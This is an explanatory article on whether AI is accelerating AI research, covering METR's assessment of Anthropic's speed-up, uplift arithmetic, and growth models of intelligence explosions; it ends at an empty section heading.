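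Nobody knows which case is closer to AI research as a whole. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains tapered off quickly when the starting agent made every change. They leave open whether the full method would have kept improving in a longer run. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small language model, so a better model can restart a stalled search. New problems also bring new easy improvements, as when engineers design a new chip.

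### Small trials for large training runs

Searching for better ways to train a large model is also hard because the obvious way to test each candidate is to train a large model with it. If each run costs $100 million, a thousand trials would cost $100 billion. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing time on each candidate, which is enough to train only a small model.

Some improvements can be tested without a training run. Engineers can time a matrix multiplication in seconds, and a faster method that gives the same result will also save time in a training run that lasts for months. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving came from this kind of improvement.

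Other improvements have carried over from small models to larger ones. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) used evolutionary search on small language models to improve the transformer, the standard design for such models. With 1.9 billion weights, the new design needed about a third of the computation to match the old one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) chose training settings on a model with 40 million weights and applied them to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and finding the settings took 7% as much computation as training it.

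When Narang and colleagues (2021) retested many proposed changes to the transformer under the same conditions, most of them made no meaningful difference. Small trials are also a poor guide to abilities that small models lack. If no small model can carry out a month-long project, researchers can't use small models to find out which training method is best for such projects. It is therefore easier for searches to make training cheaper than to discover how to train for a new ability.

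### Search without a fixed goal

Some researchers think a fixed goal is the obstacle, because the steps that lead to a great invention often look useless at first. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this with simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends. When they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that reached it, because the robots crowded into nearby dead ends. When they selected robots for ending up somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs succeeded.

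The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some support to the same idea. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

However, a maze limits where a robot can go. When Lehman and Stanley removed the maze's outer wall, the search for novelty rarely found the exit, because a robot could always do something new by wandering further away. The space of possible programs is also unbounded, so an open-ended search needs some way to tell interesting novelty from pointless novelty. Several recent systems use a language model as the evaluator, which learned what counts as interesting mostly from people.

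## How much AI already speeds up AI research

A 1% saving in Gemini's training time is easy to measure, because engineers can time the same job before and after a change. AI's effect on the overall speed of a company's research is harder to measure, because nobody can rerun the past year without AI. The best outside estimate so far comes from METR, which concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence, so smaller and older studies still help to judge whether the figure is plausible.

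### How a tenfold gain becomes less than double

Uplift is how many times faster work goes with AI help than without it. A researcher can have a large uplift at a company whose research as a whole speeds up only a little. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If a project takes 100 days and half of the work becomes ten times faster, that half takes 5 days and the other half still takes 50. The whole project then takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

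| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall, if that share goes 10× faster | Overall, if it goes 100× faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 16.8× |

In the first row, making the AI another ten times faster adds almost nothing. Extending the original tenfold speedup from half of the work to 80% of it helps much more. In AI research, the hardest part to speed up includes waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

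The formula treats the work as a fixed list, but people change what they do when some of it gets faster. Anthropic studied 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. According to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*, 27% of the work they did with Claude's help was tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Someone who finishes a ten-hour job in one hour saves nine hours only if the job needed doing. If the job was an optional chart, the gain is only the value of the chart. People can therefore report their own uplift honestly and still overstate the company's gain.

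### Developers who felt faster but were slower

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when they could. The programmers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

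The slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, because the tools have improved a great deal since and these programmers knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. By then, many participants were keeping tasks out of the study if they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with these tasks, so the new figure is likely too low.

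The programmers' misjudgement matters more than the slowdown, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a METR survey of 349 technical workers, in which the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the effect is so large. METR (2026) describes surveys as useful but flawed, mainly because people find it hard to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. The survey asked about speed and value separately, which is sensible because people can become much faster at work that has little value.

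### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that engineers in Anthropic's 2025 study could fully hand over at most a fifth of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's software. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

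Even so, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold increase implies an uplift of more than 2 for individual researchers from coding agents alone, according to METR's *Notes*. Economists often use a simple model that shows how such an argument can work. It assumes that coding and other work can partly replace each other, and that people keep spending the same share a of their time on coding. If they then produce eight times as much code, their total output grows by a factor of

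$$8^{a}$$

The overall speedup is a factor of 1.5 if coding takes a fifth of researchers' time, 2 if it takes a third and 2.8 if it takes half. These figures assume that eight times as many lines of code are eight times as useful. If they are only four times as useful, the speedup for a researcher who spends a third of the time on coding falls from 2 to about 1.6.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If this 26% had previously taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. So if Anthropic's research has doubled in speed, most of the gain must come from AI help with the work that people still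 lead.

OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. OpenAI is aiming for a more independent AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes it as "making strong progress". The announcement is evidence about what the system can do, but it doesn't establish how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

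Anthropic's early attempts to estimate its overall speed-up from AI were weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully.

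In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the indicators in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

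METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

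### Agents that did the research themselves

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI can do a whole project without researchers directing it. They used a shadow evaluation, in which agents work on a question that human researchers have also studied. The questions came from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the two results and rejected both. Running one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

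Two projects are a very small sample. The judges had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. But the agents finished the engineering, so an inability to write or run code doesn't explain the rejections. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude is better at carrying out experiments than at choosing goals.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

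METR had much better access than anyone outside an AI company had before. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied the company's data on computation, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a report that was originally about 100 pages long.

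The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic's models made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

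The unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. They make it much harder to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at the released models could argue this. The unreleased models also help explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

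METR's overall conclusion is a little less precise than its measurement. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They disagreed among themselves and hadn't expected a large acceleration. Progress depends heavily on growth in computation, and each further improvement tends to take more effort, so to double its pace a company would normally have to increase its other inputs a great deal. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

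### What it means for 80% to be due to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Nobody can observe the share directly, because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against. Researchers can estimate it in two ways.

One way to estimate AI's contribution is to look for everything else that could have sped up progress and see how much of the speedup remains unexplained. METR is confident that training computation didn't start to grow faster, so it rules that out as the cause. It also had data on the number of staff and on who had contributed to the company's progress, which helps to estimate how much more work people did. The weakness of this method is that the unexplained part includes the effects of any causes nobody thought of.

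Such a cause is easy to miss, as an earlier change in the trend shows. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that, on three of four measures, scores rose roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer at about the same time, so Epoch AI couldn't separate the effects. An analyst who knew only the scores might have credited AI help with the entire speedup. METR thinks that causes other than AI also played a large role at Anthropic in late 2025. The 80% therefore applies to the acceleration in October 2026, and the share for the whole year was probably lower.

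The other approach starts from how much AI helps individual people. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. If that gain applied to about 55% of the company's research and the rest stayed the same, research overall would go twice as fast. At 80%, it would go almost four times as fast. The polls are therefore consistent with METR's figure but do little to confirm it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

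A few months earlier, staff had reported about half as much uplift with Claude Mythos 5. In the 55% example, doubling the uplift from 6 to 12 raises the overall speed-up only from about 1.8 to 2.0, so even if staff were right that their productivity had doubled, the pace of research could have changed only a little.

The 80% is a share of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, not of its total progress. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, the additional use of AI contributes 0.8, and the rate would be 1.2 without it. The additional use of AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast and accounts for 40% of it. The table repeats this calculation for the two ends of METR's range.

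| Current rate compared with the old one | Rate without the additional AI help | Speed-up from AI | Share of current progress due to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.06× | 1.2× | 18% |
| 2× | 1.2× | 1.7× | 40% |
| 3× | 1.4× | 2.1× | 53% |

These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, when its staff already used some AI, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a somewhat larger effect.

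### Why the true figure could be lower or higher

The estimate depends a lot on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure of 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

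If Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than the scores suggest, the recent increase is smaller than it looks. If the earlier rate was 20% higher than measured, for example, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR also thinks the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

AECI also covers only well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, so a higher score may not bring an equal gain in messier work. In an earlier study summarised in METR's notes, recent AI agents wrote changes to real software, and the people who maintain that software would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

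Revenue is a rough measure of whether models have become more useful to customers, who pay for more than benchmark scores. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The combined rate rose because Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing tenfold a year, makes up more of the total, while OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year. So the revenue figures aren't evidence for or against METR's result.

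The estimate may also be too low. Some of the growth rates that METR examined had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR may have given too little weight to both.

Anyone outside Anthropic and METR has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he replied that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold details of the methods, but the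 conclusion is still hard to verify. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

METR disclosed other problems with its independence. One member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety, so METR reached no conclusion about that.

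These problems are a good reason to treat the figure of 2 as a rough estimate, but a weaker reason to think nothing has changed, because METR saw more than it could publish and moved towards a result it hadn't expected. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration".

### What AI does not yet do alone

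METR found that Anthropic's research has sped up mainly because AI assists people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" and thought such contributions could come soon.

METR also looked for anything likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or the computation available for training and experiments. But its view changed several times as more information came in, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

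If people still have to do half of the original work at the old speed, AI can at most double the overall speed. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take over some of the decisions that Anthropic's researchers still make, or to find ways to learn as much from fewer experiments.

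## Whether the improvement loop would sustain itself

A company whose research has doubled in speed may have made a one-off gain, or it may be at the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. The acceleration is self-sustaining if it would continue even if the company's hardware and staff stopped growing. For that to happen, each improvement in AI must speed up research enough that the next improvement takes less time. Otherwise progress eventually slows down, even if AI does all of the research.

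### A growth equation for AI research

The philosopher Toby Ord examines this question in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starting from an equation that economists use for research in general. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling A halves the computation a given job needs, and let L be the amount of research labour. Efficiency then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

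Here δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make about 1.74 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage improvement the same researchers make per year falls by about 29% each time efficiency doubles.

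With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Now suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed amount of computing power C. The number of AI researchers that this hardware can run rises with their efficiency, so L = CA, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

When efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2 to the power λ, and the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2 to the power β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. This ratio, called the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort.

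The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research (λ/β) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.81 times | 1.15 times |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | about 42 months |
| First ten doublings together | 56 months | about 20 years |
| All further doublings | finished by about month 64 | never finished |

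With β at 0.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 64 months, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The result shows only that something the equation leaves out must take over before then.

The threshold of 1 matters less over the next few years than in the long run. If λ is 0.8, efficiency goes to infinity with a β of 0.75 and grows ever more slowly with a β of 0.85, but the tenth doubling takes about 9 months in the first case and 16 in the second. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold if computing power keeps growing. With λ still at 0.8 and β at 1.0, efficiency eventually doubles four times for every doubling of computing power, provided that AI does all of the research and nothing else runs short.

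The equation describes growth in the supply of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more capable. But he adds that even unlimited computation might not make today's kind of system good at tasks whose results are hard to check.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb provided the best-known evidence on β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that each doubling in the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This supports Thorstad's claim that good ideas become harder to find, but it doesn't show that the loop would fail, because density doubled about 21 times over that period while research effort doubled only about four times,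 a return of around 5. Their figures for crop yields and the whole economy imply returns well below 1.

Several researchers have made similar estimates for software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used the history of computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared how quickly several kinds of software had improved with how quickly research on them had grown. Davidson and Tom Houlden, and separately Ho and Parker Whitfill, published further estimates the same year. Tadepalli lists these figures alongside his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

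| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

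Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates are uncertain partly because nobody observes λ and β directly. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of exactly 1. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they cite run from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. With the same growth in effort, the return could range from about 0.4 to 2.1.

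Effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but the computing power available for experiments has grown even faster. Some of the progress came from the extra computing power, so an estimate that counts only staff makes the return on effort look too high.

These figures also describe human researchers. A million copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than a million people would, which would lower λ. Or they might coordinate better, since they can directly share what they learn.

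### Whether experiments need more chips

In 2024 about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A software-only loop would add AI researchers without adding chips for their experiments. How much those researchers could achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If E is the computing power for experiments, and both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, research output is

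$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The table shows what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and E stays the same. The values for 1 and 0 are limits of the formula.

| σ | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ from how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. In one version of the analysis, they estimated σ to be well above 1, which would mean AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips. In another, they estimated it to be near zero, which would mean extra labour would achieve almost nothing by itself.

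The two versions use different inputs: one counts raw computing power, while the other counts how many experiments near the size of the largest current models that computing power could run. An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Suppose that computing power becomes three times cheaper compared with salaries, and companies respond by using 16 times as much of it per researcher. This looks like easy substitution, with a σ of about 2.5. But suppose that the largest models also now take 20 times as much computation to train. An experiment at that scale then costs almost seven times as much compared with a salary, yet the number of such experiments per researcher has fallen by only a fifth. Companies seem unable to replace these experiments with more research labor, and σ is only about 0.1.

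The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Changes that make training more efficient have often carried over from small models to large ones, as the *Primer* experiments showed. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) attributed most of a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help more at larger scale. According to Tadepalli, only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. This favours the pessimistic version, though Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found so many improvements that depend on scale because they were building larger models. If their hardware stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement.

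Even an intermediate σ can reverse the result of the growth equation. If σ is 1 and experiments have half the weight, AI labour has the other half, so a λ of 0.8 acts like 0.4. With β at 0.5, each doubling then takes about 7% longer than the last, whereas before, all the doublings fitted into 64 months. This assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of efficiency also let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, the shortage would disappear.

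AI might also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose total cost is the sum of the costs of two processes. If the two costs start out equal and AI can reduce only one of them, efficiency can at most double. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when an unimproved part accounts for most of the cost.

### How long one round takes

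The growth equation also assumes that every small improvement helps research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date (a vertical asymptote) unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

If every round takes at least a month, only a limited number of rounds can fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too. For an asymptote, the generation times T₁, T₂ and so on must have a finite sum:

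$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots < \infty$$

Efficiency must also keep rising without limit, but the gains per round don't have to grow. Suppose each round adds the same amount, the first takes a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years. But if every round takes the same time, efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds.

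Growth can still be faster than exponential without an asymptote. Suppose each round takes a year and squares the level of efficiency. A level of 10 becomes 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three, but it is finite at every date. In continuous time, Ord gets a similar pattern when growth is proportional to A × log A. Monthly growth that starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points each month doesn't lead to an asymptote either, although it would bring a roughly 310-fold increase within a year. Rising growth rates alone therefore don't show that growth is heading for an asymptote.

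With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 again, suppose that each round doubles efficiency and has a minimum generation time of three months. The limit takes effect from the eighth round, after about 49 months. By month 64, when efficiency in the original equation reaches infinity, it has doubled 12 times here, an increase of about 4,000-fold. After that it grows 16-fold every year until something else stops it.

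Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects such changes to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better ways to train a large model take months to produce results, and a new way to make chips can take decades. He expects growth to accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate and finally level off. That could still be dangerously fast, since a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

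*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a related limit using a reproduction number, R, borrowed from the study of epidemics. R divides how much an improvement helps later research by how much harder the next improvement becomes. Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that benefit survives testing and deployment, leaving a 6% gain. If the next improvement is 5% harder to find, R is 6/5, or 1.2. Small improvements lead to larger ones as long as R stays above 1.

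However fast research becomes, the effect of a small improvement can't grow faster than

$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

where τ is the time from one improvement to its effect on research. If R is 1.5 and τ is six months, the effect doubles at best every ten months or so. Burtsev also finds that R can fall below 1 again as the opportunities within one approach run out, so self-amplifying progress may be only a phase.

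His model extends Hanson's argument that improvements spread between firms. If each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, their combined R is 1.1, so the industry has a self-amplifying loop that neither company has alone. Sharing improvements may keep any one company from pulling far ahead while speeding up all of them.

### Whether today's loop is strong enough

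Cunningham and colleagues compare the loop's current strength with the strength it would need to sustain itself. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that a model needs about 15% more effective compute to score one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume a return to research of 1, which means that 15% more research effort eventually brings 15% more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

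Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI sped up engineering at all. In 2026 Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% a point. The threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think four is very probably too high, since people overestimate their own gains and labour is only one input to research. Others at METR dispute the estimate by Kwa (2026) that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' output. A gain of exactly two would work out at about 4% a point.

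These estimates suggest that the loop wasn't sustaining itself, but this depends heavily on the return to research. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models lowers the threshold to about 8%, which the loop passes, while the chess estimate of 0.83 raises it to almost 19%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point has recently added more than earlier points did. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

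The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much wider. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, that would mean each ECI point adds only about 1.5% to 3%. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and superhuman AI in fields where computers can check the answers, but he doubts that the loop will sustain itself without a major conceptual breakthrough.

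Part of his evidence is how often AI still needs help with real research. On OpenAI's own research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. A research project contains many such steps, so this is a good reason to doubt that AI can soon run whole projects alone. It is weaker evidence about how strong the loop would be, because AI can greatly speed up research even if people have to correct its mistakes.

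Outside the software loop, better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips, which make the next AI better. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues that includes this effect, growing revenue can make a software loop self-sustaining even if it would be too weak alone. They expect the economic feedback to be slower because companies need time to sell products and build data centres. A self-sustaining acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at optimising algorithms and other checkable work but not at the less well-defined tasks that matter to most of the economy.

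### Cheaper AI against more capable AI

In the growth equation, enough weak researchers are equal to one strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

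In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI becomes both cheaper and capable of more tasks. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks that people still do eventually limit the pace of progress. If it only becomes capable of more tasks, the same computing power has to cover more of them, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

How much people limit the speed of research depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, research can go at most ten times as fast, even with unlimited AI labour, because people who drop everything else can do only ten times as much of the remaining tenth. With Tadepalli's central value for substitution between tasks, σ = 0.61, research can go at most about 370 times as fast.

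He measures each kind of progress by its return, which again has to exceed 1. For efficiency, the calculation is a growth rate of 0.92 a year divided by 0.86 for research staff, or 1.07. (These are logarithmic rates, so 0.92 means about 2.5-fold.)

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth that he attributes to software, since a loop with fixed hardware can't rely on bigger training runs. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability.

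Both numbers are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran his model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the ranges in published research.

| Return | Central value | 95% interval | Runs with a return above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. That figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the data come from periods when companies were adding people and chips. His firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove about 45% of the uncertainty over the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

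The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of them would stop the acceleration. It also treats AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient, and it never lets AI automate research completely. Leaving out the chips makes the 49% figure look too high, while the other two simplifications may make it too low.

### What METR's November findings change

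METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before doesn't give a value for λ, β or σ. Anthropic's staff, computing power and use of AI were all changing at the same time, so the overall speedup doesn't show how much each contributed or what would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing.

The finding does bear on the 9%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so the extra speed must have come from better algorithms, data and methods. METR's central figures put the rate at 2 now, 1 before, and 1.2 without the additional help from AI. If training compute contributed 0.5 throughout, AI raised the rest from 0.7 to 1.5, a factor of about 2.1. If Anthropic's models gained 20 points over the year, each point raised the non-compute part by about 4%, well below the 15% threshold. But if nearly all of AI's effect came with the last five points,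 each of those raised it by about 16%. METR's result is therefore compatible with a loop above or below the threshold.

METR also reported no strong diminishing returns, according to thezvi. That would be evidence against a high β, but the redactions and METR's own doubts about future bottlenecks make it weak. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure Anthropic hasn't disclosed for its own research. If AI labour is growing that quickly, estimates that count only human staff are already out of date.

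### Experiments that would measure the loop

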